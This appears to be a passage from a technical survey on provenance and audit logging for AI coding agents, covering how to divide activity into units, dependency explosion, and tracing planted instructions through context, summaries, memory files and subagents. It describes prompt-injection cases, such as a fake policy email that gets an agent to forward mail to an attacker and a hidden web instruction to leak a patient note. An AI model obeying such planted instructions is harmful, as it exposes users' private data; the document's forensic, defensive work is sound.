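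The version of ExecWeave that takes snapshots at intervals can easily miss short-lived processes. It detected 18 of 30 child processes that ran for about 16 milliseconds when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. An audit log that covers `fork` and `execve` avoids this problem because the kernel writes an entry for each new process, however briefly it runs.

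Labeling a process when it starts is safer than looking for a match later. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the necessary mechanism, but uses it to limit how much memory each command uses. A wrapper around `bash` intercepts every `bash -c` command and puts it in its own control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together. New processes join their parent's group, so the command's descendants normally end up there too. If an audit tool copied the group's name into each log entry, the investigator wouldn't have to match commands by time.

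The wrapper doesn't cover tools that run inside the runtime, and it can be hard to install. *TideSand* (2026) adapted AgentCgroup for a comparison but couldn't create a group for each call because of how its containers start commands. It instead used one group for the whole sandbox and relied on requests to the model to separate the calls.

Labelling by container works well for whole sessions. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each session in its own container with its own recorder. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, they recorded 8,240 events and found none in the wrong session's log. But starting a new container for every tool call would be slow. In the AgentCgroup measurements, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time.

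### Self-contained and content-carrying calls

A compiler run fits a tool-call unit well because the compiler reads its inputs and writes its output within one call, so the data in the output comes from files read in that call. The same is true of a test run that reads the code and writes a report.

Agents spend a lot of time on this kind of work. Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 33 programming tasks and found that test runs took up 73.3% of the time spent on Bash commands. If all 200 commands in the invented session were self-contained, tool-call units would leave only the 600 real dependencies.

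A file edit is different because the model supplies the content as an argument. *AT-AT* (2026) reproduces part of the description of the edit tool in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The tool takes the old text and the new text, and it fails if the old text doesn't match the file. The model therefore has to copy the old text from something it read earlier, and it may base the new text on anything it has read. In such a content-carrying call, the runtime writes the text to disk, but the reads that the text is based on happened in earlier calls.

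Those reads may have happened much earlier. Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that, across 144 tasks, Read calls were concentrated in the first 30% of a task, while Edit calls were spread evenly throughout.

A tool's name doesn't reliably show which kind of call it is. A Bash command can include the full text of a new file, so the shell writes content that came from the model. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a setup in which Bash is the agent's only tool for working with a repository, so the agent has to make even ordinary edits through shell commands. One command can also mix the two kinds. For example, `git commit -m "Fix timeout"` takes the files from disk and the message from the model.

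If the agent in the 200-step session used file tools instead of the shell, it would make 600 Read calls and 200 calls that each write a new file. No call would both read an input and write an output, so a graph built from strict tool-call units would be very small but would miss every real dependency between inputs and outputs.

### An edit and the reads that explain it

In a smaller example, a user asks an agent to set the timeout in `client.py` to the value in `limits.md`. The model requests both files in one reply, then requests the edit in the next.

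| Time | Event | Tool call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Runtime reads `limits.md`, which gives a timeout of 30 seconds | Read |
| 2 | Runtime reads `client.py`, which contains `timeout = 10` | Read |
| 3 | Runtime sends both results to the model | |
| 4 | Runtime receives a reply that requests the edit | |
| 5 | Runtime reads `client.py` to find the old text | Edit |
| 6 | Runtime writes `client.py` with `timeout = 30` | Edit |

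The new version of `client.py` really depends on both files. Under rules like ProTracer's, the sources listed for the write at time 6 depend on where the unit begins:

| Start of the unit | Sources listed for the write, apart from the runtime |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the session | `limits.md`, `client.py`, the connection to the model provider |
| Start of the Edit tool (time 5) | the earlier version of `client.py` |
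| Arrival of the model's reply (time 4) | the connection to the model provider, the earlier version of `client.py` |

If the unit starts when the tool runs, a backward query from the edit can't reach `limits.md`. An investigator looking for a planted instruction in that file would find the changed line but no explanation for it. If the agent had created a new file instead, the write would have no source.

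Starting the unit at the model's reply adds a real source, because the text `timeout = 30` arrived over that connection. But every edit in the session has the same source, so that source alone doesn't help the investigator choose between files. To go further back, the query would have to move from the reply to the request at time 3, which contains the whole conversation and so links the edit to everything the agent has read.

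It is still better to start the unit at the model's reply, because this keeps the arguments with the action they caused and gives later analysis a place to attach the missing links. However, the unit then also includes any time the user spends approving the call, when the runtime may be doing unrelated work.

Some runtimes keep a record that supplies part of the missing information. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that blocks changes to an existing file unless the agent has already read all of it in the same session. An investigator could use that record to connect the edit to the earlier read of `client.py`. The rule doesn't require the agent to have read `limits.md`, the source of the new value, so the edit's link to that file would still be missing.

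### File tools and parallel calls

The runtime also does its own bookkeeping while a tool runs. During an edit, Claude Code copies the old file for its checkpoint and adds to its session file. If time were the only criterion, these writes would count as outputs of the edit. The tool's arguments distinguish them from the edit's actual output, since they contain the path to `client.py` and not the checkpoint. The bookkeeping should stay in the graph, attributed to the runtime, because an attacker could also use those files to pass information.

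Shell commands cause the opposite problem, because their arguments often don't name the files they change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose undo log covers changes made with its file tools but misses those made by shell commands, such as when `npm install` modifies `package-lock.json`. So OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project at steps that modify files. Codeflow, the environment in *SWE-MILE*, compares the repository before and after each tool call and attributes any changes to that call. This finds a command's outputs within the repository, but not the inputs they came from.

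Parallel calls overlap in time, but if the model requests three shell commands at once, the investigator can still separate them by process ancestry. Calls to file tools that run inside the runtime are harder to separate, but the file paths usually distinguish them unless two calls use the same file.

When neither method works, the investigator can merge the calls into one unit. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) links all the calls in a reply to that reply because they came from a single decision. Merging them completely would add false dependencies. For example, four parallel commands that each read three files and write one have 12 real dependencies, but a merged unit could have up to 48. Even 48 is far fewer than a long session would have if it were treated as one unit.

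### Shells and jobs that outlast a call

With Anthropic's Bash tool for developers, one shell stays open across many tool calls. Programs started in it descend from that shell, not from a process created for a particular call. The calls can be separated by time if the shell handles them one by one. Some built-in commands, such as `cd`, start no new process, so ExecWeave doesn't try to match them.

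But the shell can also carry data from one call to another in memory:

```
call 4:  KEY=$(cat key.txt)
call 9:  echo "$KEY" > config.ini
```

The assignment is easy here, but strict units would still miss the link from `key.txt` to `config.ini`. Linking each call to all earlier calls in the same shell would restore it but also add many false dependencies. Starting a new shell for every call avoids the problem. The agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) works this way, so shell variables disappear between calls. Only changes to files remain, and an audit log can record them.

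Background jobs are a problem for any method based on time. Suppose the agent starts a development server in call 12, and the server writes a cache file while call 15 is editing a style sheet. A method that uses only time would assign the cache file to call 15, and Codeflow's comparison of snapshots presumably would too. Tracing the server's process ancestry correctly assigns the file to call 12.

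However, the ancestry has to come from the original `fork` entries. If a process's parent exits first, Linux gives the process a new parent. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that its tracker can then link a finished process to a system process such as `systemd` instead of the process that started it. A control group would also work, because a process stays in its group when its parent exits.

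Once the server is assigned to call 12, it is a unit that may last for the rest of the session. If the server rereads each file after the agent edits it, every new output seems to depend on all the earlier versions of the files, which is dependency explosion on a smaller scale. BEEP's method might divide the server further if it is a compiled program with an event loop.

### Tool servers and subagents

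A local tool server usually starts before the calls it handles, so its process ancestry doesn't identify any of those calls. If the server handles one request at a time, the system calls it makes between reading a request and writing the response belong to that request.

A server that handles several requests at once needs another method. MCP messages use JSON-RPC, in which a response repeats the ID of its request. If the server wrote that ID to its own log whenever it started or finished a piece of work, an investigator could divide its activity by request, much as OmegaLog does. Data in the server's cache could still pass from one call to the next unnoticed. Wong and Chen point out that when the server is on another machine, the local record shows only the call and the network connection.

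A subagent is an agent that another agent starts through a tool call. In the AgentCgroup measurements, subagent calls lasted about 18 seconds on average, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for Bash commands. Subagent calls are long because the subagent runs its own loop and makes its own tool calls. A subagent that runs 20 commands, each with three reads and one write, would have 630 dependencies if the whole call were one unit, but only 60 if each command were a separate, self-contained unit.

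The natural solution is to nest the units, as BEEP does with loops inside loops. The subagent's calls become smaller units within the call that started it. This requires records that show which agent made each call, because a subagent may run in the same process as its parent and several subagents may work at once. Wong and Chen report that some runtimes supply this information. Without it, an investigator can't use time and ancestry to separate the file tool calls of two subagents in one process, and would have to treat those calls as one unit wherever they overlap.

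Even well-separated subagents can affect one another through files. Zheng, Yu and colleagues used AgentSight to monitor six subagents working on the same code and found that some were waiting for files that others had locked. A provenance graph would link two subagents whenever one read a file that the other had written, but it wouldn't normally show that a lock had changed the order of their work.

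### How published systems divide an agent's activity

The survey of agent provenance by Wang and colleagues describes graphs whose nodes include tool calls, instructions, memories and observations. Some systems build such graphs from the agent's own records. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a plugin for OpenClaw. *Agent libOS* (2026) works at a lower level, linking each model call to the tool it requested and to the operations the runtime performed, but it isn't designed to cover the whole machine.

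*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) comes close to using shell commands as units. It proposes a filesystem that reports which files each command read or changed and lets the user undo the changes. This would work well for self-contained commands. Because the reports come from the filesystem, they wouldn't show what a command sent over the network.

Agent-Warden records process and file activity in the kernel but has no units for individual tool calls. It uses a single marker for all processes and files connected to the agent, so the marker alone can't show which of 200 tool calls produced a file. Processes pass the marker to their children and to files they write, and other processes pick it up by reading those files. When a child process exits, Agent-Warden also links it to its parent, whether or not the parent used its output. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this can create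 false dependencies. In their tests, Agent-Warden correctly traced a staged chain of file accesses in every repeated run and slowed the workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's activity at each user prompt. It gives each prompt an ID and attaches that ID to the processes, files and network connections that the agent then uses. If a process with one ID opens a file with another, AgentLoupe can record a link between the two prompts without merging them.

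In one test, an agent installed a script for the system's scheduler to run every hour. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so ancestry alone would not have linked the script's activity to the agent. AgentLoupe had stored the prompt's ID with the script file, which let it trace the script's later network connection back to the prompt. In another test, AgentLoupe linked a harmful command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had written into a shared file. AgentLoupe slowed three Claude Code tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

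Prompts are larger units than tool calls. In Zhu and colleagues' session logs, one user request led to an average of 10.8 tool calls. With the invented pattern of three reads and one write per call, about 17% of the dependencies in a unit of that length would be real, compared with about 2% in a session of average length.

Bao and colleagues list dependency explosion as a remaining risk and say they have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones. The papers on AgentSight and ExecWeave don't report such error rates for real agent sessions either.

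## How the context window links tool calls together again

Units work well for a server because its requests usually have little to do with one another. When Apache sends one visitor `form.html`, it doesn't matter which page the previous visitor requested. But an agent's tool calls belong to a single task, and the model chooses each one after receiving the results of the earlier ones. If a test run reports an error in `parser.py`, the next call will probably open `parser.py`.

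Not every task needs these links. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed series of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are. Its example is sending the top three emails in a mailbox to someone on Slack. An agent can plan both calls in advance and pass the emails along without reading them. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools. Most debugging is also data-dependent.

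A runtime such as Codex CLI stores the conversation and sends all of it, including earlier tool results, with each request to the model. ProTracer's rules and BEEP's test can give opposite results for this stored conversation, and neither result helps an investigator much. The papers on ProTracer and BEEP don't cover AI agents, so the two derivations below are inferences from the published rules.

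### The context under ProTracer's rules

Suppose someone marks the context, *C*, as a memory location that links units. A unit then has to start slightly before the model's reply, when the runtime assembles the request. Otherwise the runtime would read the context in one unit and act on the reply in the next. If we again treat the agent and its commands as one process, unit *j* of the invented 200-step session goes like this:

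```
unit begins          UT = {runtime}
reads the context    UT = {runtime} ∪ MT[C]
reads three files    UT = {runtime} ∪ MT[C] ∪ {three new files}
writes its output    the log entry lists UT
stores the result    MT[C] = UT
```

The second line immediately restores everything that the first line removed.

The rest follows by induction. The context contains no files before the first unit. If it contains 3(*j* − 1) files when unit *j* begins, the unit inherits them all and adds three, so the context contains 3*j* files when the next unit begins.

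| Unit | Files inherited from the context | Files listed for the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 90 | 267 | 270 |
| 200 | 597 | 600 |

The last column adds up to 60,300 over the whole session, the same as with no units at all.

If each message had its own taint set, the unit would still pick up every set, because the runtime sends every message to the model. ProTracer could shorten the log by treating the context like a file, with a single timestamped taint. Each step would then add two log entries, one for its output and one for the new version of the context, and each entry would list three files and the previous version. The 400 entries would list about 1,600 sources instead of 60,300. But a backward query from the last output would follow those versions back to step 1 and still return all 600 files.

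Costa and colleagues use a similar rule in FIDES, a system that attaches security labels to data to block risky tool calls. A model's response takes the labels of every message in the request. They say this rule is "sound but may be overly conservative". One untrusted tool result therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted from then on. *RTBAS* (2025), another defense against planted instructions, also requires each new message's label to reflect both the current context and the tool's result.

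ProTracer might not mark the context. It finds memory links through training runs, as BEEP does, so whether it marks the context depends on BEEP's test.

### The context under BEEP's test

BEEP keeps an instruction as a possible link between units only if it never accesses the same heap object in more than one unit. Suppose the runtime stores the conversation as a list of messages. The instruction that adds a message writes to a new object each time, so BEEP keeps that instruction. BEEP discards the instruction that reads the list to build a request, because it reads the message from step 3 in unit 4 and again in every later unit.

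BEEP's backward query only searches for writes that match a recorded read, so the recorded writes are useless without the reads. BEEP would therefore ignore the context, as it does Apache's log buffer, leaving only the 600 dependencies within the steps.

But the state of the log buffer has no effect on the page that Apache sends, whereas an agent runtime reads old messages because the model needs them to choose what to do. Suppose the agent reads a README at step 3 that requires all timeouts to be in milliseconds, then sets a timeout to 30,000 at step 90. A backward query from that edit would return the three files from step 90 and miss the README. It would miss a planted instruction in the same way.

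Vim is a better comparison. Lee and colleagues note that Vim loads the files being edited into memory buffers, which carry data from one iteration of its event loop to another. BEEP therefore kept six of Vim's instructions as links.

The result for an agent also depends on how its runtime stores the conversation. Some runtimes might keep it as one long text and copy that text into a new block of memory whenever they add something. One unit would then write each block and the next would read it, so the link should pass BEEP's test.

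| How the runtime stores the conversation | What it reads for each request | BEEP's decision | Dependencies over 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list of messages | The same objects as before, plus new ones | Ignore the link | 600 |
| One text, copied each time | A new object | Keep the link | 60,300 |

Both runtimes could send the model the same text and get the same replies. If the provider stored the conversation instead, the runtime might not need to read the old messages, and BEEP would have no memory access to test.

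Ma and colleagues warn that dependency explosion may remain in programs with no event loop. An agent runtime has a clear loop, so the boundaries between iterations are easy to find, but the iterations aren't independent.

### Possible and actual influence

Old text in the context often has no effect on the next action. A directory listing from step 3 probably doesn't matter at step 90, even though the model still receives it. The 60,300 figure therefore includes text that could have influenced an action but may not have. Ignoring the context, as the smaller graph does, still isn't justified, because some old text does matter and the log doesn't show which.

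The survey of agent provenance by Wang and colleagues makes the same distinction. An investigator can't establish actual dependence from the log alone and needs further evidence, such as a replay of the run with an input removed. The model's own explanation isn't enough either, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note without mentioning it.

Looking for copied text can also miss an influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a fake policy email telling it to forward all mail to an attacker's address. The agent later forwards an ordinary customer message. That message contains none of the policy's text, but the agent wouldn't have forwarded it without the policy.

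One way to test whether an earlier tool result influenced a later call is to replace the result with neutral text and see whether the call disappears or its arguments change.

Applying this test to every pair of an output and a file from an earlier step would take 59,700 model runs for the 200-step session, and one run per pair might not be enough because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Removing one file at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two files contain the same instruction, removing either one may change nothing, even though the instruction caused the edit.

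### How far back the links go

An investigator cannot safely ignore old messages, because they can influence much later steps. *GRADE* (2026), which separates the order of an agent's steps from what each step used, reports that the median distance between linked steps was 2 to 4 steps in coding and web-browsing runs. But for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the longest link in a run had a median length of 40 steps. In tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the median link was 14.5 steps long, and 76% of links covered at least 10 steps.

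These figures come from recorded accesses, so they don't prove that the later step relied on the earlier one. *GRADE* also includes a preregistered test that compared the recovered dependencies with a rewired version in which each step kept the same number of dependencies. Within a single collection of runs, the test didn't distinguish between the two, so it doesn't support the particular links or their lengths.

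Even if the distances are right, a cutoff doesn't work well. Suppose an investigator links each call in the 200-step session only to itself and the nine calls before it. This leaves 5,865 direct dependencies, about a tenth of the original number. However, a backward query follows chains of dependencies, from step 200 to step 191, then to step 182, and so on back to the beginning, so it still returns all 600 files. Stopping the query after one link would return fewer files, but in tau-bench it would also exclude the 76% of links that span 10 steps or more.

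### Dropping and summarizing old messages

When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the runtime can drop the oldest messages. In the README example, the model might no longer receive the file at step 90. But it might still receive its edit from step 60, which uses milliseconds because the README was in the context when the model wrote it. The model can follow the same convention at step 90 by copying the unit from that edit.

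Under ProTracer's rules, if each message had its own taint set, every message stored after step 3 would list the README as a source, so dropping the original would not change the later sets. The session would still have 60,300 dependencies as long as one recent message remained.

If the agent instead restarted after step 100 with an empty context, and no files connected the two halves, each half would have 15,150 dependencies, for a total of 30,300.

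A runtime can also have the model summarize the old messages and then replace them with the summary. Under Costa and colleagues' rule, the summary takes the labels of everything the model received when writing it, so if the agent carries a summary across step 100, the total returns to 60,300.

One of their examples shows why a summary should keep these labels. An agent reads three emails, summarizes them and sends the summary to a colleague. If the same model reads the emails and requests that the summary be sent, the request fails the safety policy because the model's context contained untrusted emails, and summarizing them doesn't make their content trustworthy.

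Rewriting can also hide where information came from. Cai and colleagues describe a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its report. The report reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying any text from the note.

Once a summary replaces old messages, their information can reach later calls only through the summary, any messages that remain, and files or other stored data. If the summary leaves out the README's instruction, the instruction is less likely to influence later calls directly. It could still influence them indirectly, because the model might have followed a planted instruction about what to leave out.

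Summaries also make influence harder to test. When the context still contains the original messages, an investigator can replace one result and rerun the next request. After the runtime has merged a hundred results into a summary, the investigator has to generate a new summary without the suspicious result, and the new summary may differ in other ways. The investigator can generate it only if the runtime kept the original messages and a record of which ones it summarized.

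### Memory files

Some agents save notes for later sessions. If an agent keeps them in an ordinary file, the audit log can record one session writing the file and another reading it, so this link is visible without access to the runtime's memory. But the file can also carry the whole history of one session into the next.

Suppose an agent ends a 200-step session by writing a memory file, then reads that file at the start of a second 200-step session. Each of the 200 new outputs appears to depend on all 600 files from the first session, which adds 120,000 dependencies. The two sessions then have 240,600 dependencies in total, the same number as a single 400-step session, even if the memory file contains only a sentence about how to run the tests.

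Cai and colleagues give an example of how a tracker can make the opposite mistake. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in a database on day 1. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. A tracker that discards its labels when a session ends would find the figure in the report but have no record of the original document.

The NeuroTaint system saves the labels with the stored note and restores them when the agent retrieves it. It checks whether the note affected a later action rather than counting retrieval alone as influence. Labels for individual notes are more precise than the audit log, which would show that the agent opened the database but not which note it used. But if the labels followed ProTracer's rules, a note written at the end of the 200-step session would still list all 600 files as its sources.

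## Narrowing the links between tool calls

If every tool call inherits the whole context, the 200-step session keeps all 60,300 dependencies, but if none inherits anything, an edit at step 90 loses its link to the README that the agent read at step 3. An investigator can get a graph between these extremes by adding a link only where the log contains evidence for it, such as a filename that one call returned and a later call used. The runtime can also limit what the model receives, so that fewer real links can form.

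### Links that need evidence in the log

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, rebuild a provenance graph from an agent's log after the run has finished. Their system has one node for each tool call and one for each thing a call took in or returned, such as a file or a number. It extracts keys from each returned item, meaning strings that identify it, such as a storage ID, a filename or a web address. It then looks for those keys in the arguments of later calls. An item *e* from call *j* gets a link to call *i* if

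*K*(*e*) ∩ refs(*i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*

Here *K*(*e*) is the item's set of keys, and refs(*i*) is the set of references in the later call's arguments. If step 12 creates `results_7.csv` and step 60 passes that name to a plotting tool, the graph links step 60 to step 12 but not to the 47 steps between them.

Two calls can also share a search term, a column name or a value. This is weaker evidence, so AgentTrails stores such matches only as candidates. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and fits the graph's format. A link that passes these checks can still be wrong. The graph keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so an investigator can choose to trust only the exact matches.

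In one demonstration, AgentTrails showed how several quantities in a physics calculation fed into one intermediate value, which two later calculations used. Calculations like this probably suit the method because each tool returns a definite value for the next one. Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependencies by hand in 10 traces and call their preliminary results promising, but they have not yet given accuracy figures.

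*GRADE* labels each dependency by how anyone knows about it. An observed link comes from an access that the log shows, a declared link comes from extra logging that someone added, and an inferred link comes from an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each step used every earlier step. The paper applies three rules to six collections of agent runs:

| Runs | What a step depends on |
| --- | --- |
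| Customer service (tau-bench) | For a write to the database, every earlier database read |
| Customer service (tau2-bench) | The latest earlier step that produced an identifier the step uses |
| Three coding collections and one of web browsing | The latest earlier step that accessed the same file or other resource |

All of these links count as observed, although the tau-bench rule is just the conservative rule applied to a database. An investigator therefore needs to know which rule produced a link as well as its label.

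A session of *n* steps would have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links if each step used every earlier step, or 19,900 links for 200 steps. Across the six collections, the median run had between 0.1% and 1.8% of the possible links. At those rates, a 200-step session would have roughly 20 to 360 links.

A method that keeps few links may still keep the wrong ones. *GRADE* evaluates its links by whether they help predict which runs fail, but this is a poor test of individual links. On SWE-Gym, a collection of coding runs, a model using the recovered links scored 0.804, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a model that assumed every step used every earlier step scored 0.828. The paper notes that no large collection of agent runs has labels showing which earlier steps each step actually relied on.

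*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* uses similar evidence to measure how close a planted instruction is to a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It starts with a graph that links each event to the next, then adds four kinds of links:

1. A write to a stored item, such as a note, to a later read of that item.
2. A result that returns an identifier to a later call that uses the same identifier.
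3. A model reply to all the tool calls it requested.
4. A tool call to its own result.

In one run of 26 events, the planted instruction came 16 steps before the email, but the extra links connected them in five steps. Across 360 runs with four models, the extra links shortened the path for 96.9% of 454 pairs of an instruction and a sensitive action, with a median reduction of nine steps. Without the fourth kind of link, which is the most common and arguably joins two halves of one event, the path was shorter for 91.0% of pairs. On a set of banking tasks, again without those links, it was shorter for 33.8% of 231 pairs. The banking runs were much shorter and had no notes for the agent to save and reread.

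These shorter distances don't make the graph more selective. Every graph in the paper keeps the links between consecutive events, so a forward query from the planted instruction would still return everything after it. To get a smaller result, an investigator would have to remove those links and rely on the other four kinds. Even a short path isn't evidence of causation. The paper found no statistically significant relationship between the amount of shortening and whether an attack succeeded, after accounting for the number of steps, the type of attack and the model.

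### What matching misses

Exact matching can easily miss a real influence. For example, the arguments of the timeout edit in `client.py` contained the value from `limits.md` but not the file's name. A search for shared values would find the 30, but it would also find every other file that contains a 30. The README's rule about milliseconds might share no distinctive string with the edit that followed it.

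Decisions are harder still, because the evidence may be an action that the agent didn't take. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a choice between two nearly equivalent providers. The user had earlier ruled one out, then withdrawn that preference. When the researchers removed the original message but left the agent's own later text, the agent avoided that provider 80% of the time, compared with 32% for an agent that had never received the preference. None of its answers stated the withdrawn reason, so searching them for it would have found nothing.

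Matching can also create false dependencies. Suppose the agent lists a directory at step 10 and edits one of the listed files at step 70 because the user asked for that file by name. The filename appears in both steps, so the rule links them, even though the agent would have made the same edit without the listing.

Better logging solves part of the problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, 2026) assume a runtime that records which memories, claims and tool results each step cites. Their method for repairing an agent's memory follows those citations rather than time order, because a later step may be unrelated, valid work. They warn that missing links leave contamination untraced and extra links lead to unnecessary repairs. Citations supplied by the model are self-reports, which the survey of agent provenance by Wang and colleagues treats as the weakest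 kind of evidence.

### Fresh contexts as boundaries

The second approach changes how the agent works. The runtime starts each task with a fresh context, either in the main agent or in a subagent, instead of continuing one long conversation. This context contains a description of the task and perhaps some file names. When the task ends, the runtime keeps the files the task produced and sometimes a short result.

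This makes ProTracer's reset rule appropriate. The model no longer receives the old messages, so their sources don't belong in the new unit's taint set. Starting a new context therefore breaks the flow of information, much like starting a new `sshd` process for each connection.

If the agent in the 200-step session gets a fresh context every 20 steps and no files connect the contexts, each context has at most 3 × 20 × 21 / 2 = 630 dependencies. The ten contexts together have at most 6,300, about a tenth of the original number.

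Deleting a suspicious message from an existing context does not have the same effect. Yao and colleagues tested this with small open models on three sets of tasks. When they removed the source but kept the answers, summaries and plans the model had derived from it, the unwanted information reappeared in 84%, 94% and 39% of cases. It never reappeared when they rebuilt the whole session without the source. A fresh context therefore has to leave out the agent's later text as well as the original message.

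The remaining routes are the task description, the files and the returned result. An audit log can record the files. The description and the result may pass only through the runtime's memory, so the runtime has to log them and the point where each context begins. Long-lived shells, tool servers and automatically loaded memory files can also carry information across the boundary.

The task description is a particular problem when another agent writes it. Suppose a main agent assigns tasks to ten subagents, one at a time, and receives a paragraph from each. When it describes the tenth task, its context contains nine results, and a planted instruction in any of them could affect the description. The conservative rule would then link the subagents again through the main agent. If each subagent returns only "passed" or "failed", there is much less room for a planted instruction, but even one word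 can determine what the main agent does next.

A fresh context also removes information the agent needs. At step 90, the context might no longer include the README's rule on milliseconds, a restriction the user mentioned at step 5, or a fix that had already failed. The agent may then repeat work or make an avoidable mistake. Passing the README to each task restores the rule and gives the graph a visible link to the README. If the README contains a planted instruction, however, every later task also receives that instruction, and a forward query should mark all of them.

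Boundaries therefore work best between tasks that need little from each other. Placing them between ten independent bug reports would work well, but placing them within the 200-step diagnosis of a single bug would not.

### Undoing a bad file from step 30

These choices make a practical difference when someone needs to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it considered, and that even fewer systems could reverse effects outside the agent. Most of the surveyed systems don't record which decisions a faulty memory led to, so no one can narrow down which actions need repair.

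Suppose the agent reads a bad file at step 30 of the 200-step session. The file really affects three writes. The first is the output of step 30 itself. The second is a note at step 35, which the agent writes while the bad text is still in its context. The third is the output of step 90, where the agent reads the note. The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Each step reads three files and then writes one.
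- The note is the only file from an earlier step that the agent uses again.
- Within a unit, a forward query marks every write that follows the bad input. It also follows files from the step that wrote them to any step that reads them.
- Fresh contexts begin at steps 1, 21, 41 and so on. Each receives the user's original request but no summary of earlier work.
- The agent makes the same reads and writes whether or not the runtime resets its context.

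| How the graph divides the session | Writes marked | Needless reverts | Affected writes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One node for the whole process | 171 (steps 30–200) | 168 | 0 |
| Isolated tool calls | 1 (step 30) | 0 | 2 |
| Fresh context every 20 steps | 22 (steps 30–40 and 90–100) | 19 | 0 |

With isolated tool calls, the graph contains the link from the note to step 90, but the query never reaches it because nothing connects step 30 to step 35. As a result, two bad files stay in place.

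With fresh contexts, the query marks the 11 writes from step 30 to the end of that step's context. One of these is the note, which leads to the 11 writes from step 90 to step 100. If the query ignored file links, it would stop after the first 11 writes and miss step 90.

How well exact matching works depends on whether the note names the bad file. If it does, and the query follows only matched links, the query marks exactly the three affected writes. If the note paraphrases the file without naming it, the result is the same as for isolated calls.

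The figure of 22 also depends on where the contexts begin and what passes between them. The query would mark 32 writes with a fresh context every 50 steps, and 71 with one every 100 steps. If each context passed a summary to the next, the conservative rule would again mark all 171 writes. With a fresh context every 10 steps, the bad text would be gone from the context by step 35, so the agent might never write the harmful note. The last assumption would then fail, because the reset would have changed what the agent does as well as how the graph represents it.

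### Needless reverts and damage left in place

In this example, fresh contexts are clearly better than a single node, since both find all three bad writes but fresh contexts cause far fewer needless reverts. The choice between fresh contexts and isolated calls depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Fresh contexts cause 19 needless reverts and isolated calls miss two bad writes, so isolated calls would be preferable only if missing one bad write did less harm than 9.5 needless reverts. That might be true if the bad file merely caused an odd choice of variable names, but hardly if it caused the agent to install a backdoor.

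A user can also review the marked writes before reverting them. This is manageable for 22 changes, but reviewing 171 may take longer than redoing the work. In a real project, a needless revert can also break later edits that build on the one removed.

Wang, Yu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in 150 test cases, in which a faulty memory had already affected an agent's answer. Their method replays only the affected steps that matter for the answer. They compared it with a version that replays nearly everything:

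| Measure | Selective replay | Broad replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected answers | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Corrected cases in which the error came back | 26.6% | 7.1% |
| Share of steps replayed | 12.3% | 75.5% |
| Calls to the model per case | 5.7 | 24.0 |

The researchers repeated the last user request in a new session with the repaired memory to see whether an error came back. The two versions corrected the first answer about equally often, so testing only that answer would have missed the main disadvantage of selective replay.

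To avoid needless repairs, the method also keeps an affected item if it has another trusted source, even if that source supports only part of the item. For example, it could keep a travel plan whose destination came from a reliable source even though the budget came from the faulty memory. Without this rule, the error still came back in 26.5% of corrected cases, so the rule doesn't explain the high recurrence.

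Even with a perfect list of writes, reverting them doesn't fully repair the session. If the user reverts the note at step 35, the project has no note, but an agent that had never read the bad file might have written a good one. Yao and colleagues found the same problem when they removed everything derived from the unwanted information and regenerated nothing. The information never reappeared, but the agent's later actions still differed from those of an agent that had never received it. Somebody has to redo the affected steps to recover the missing work.

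### Testing whether a partition is accurate

A log isn't enough to determine which dependencies are real, so people who label links by hand can't be sure of them either. Their labels can still show whether a method finds obvious links, such as the reuse of a file.

For a stronger test, a researcher could give an agent a file with a harmless but recognizable instruction, such as to use an unusual unit or naming convention, and see which outputs follow it. The test should cover instructions that reach an output through the same tool call, the context, a note, a summary or a subagent's result. For each way of dividing the session, the researcher would count the affected outputs it misses and the unaffected ones it marks as affected.

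The results need a comparison with chance, because a query that marks more writes will also find more bad ones. In the undo example, 22 writes picked at random from steps 30 to 200 would include about 0.4 of the three affected writes on average, while fresh contexts include all three. The rewired graphs in *GRADE*, in which each step keeps its number of dependencies, provide a stricter comparison. If a partition did no better than such a graph, the result would show only that the partition produces a graph of a suitable size.

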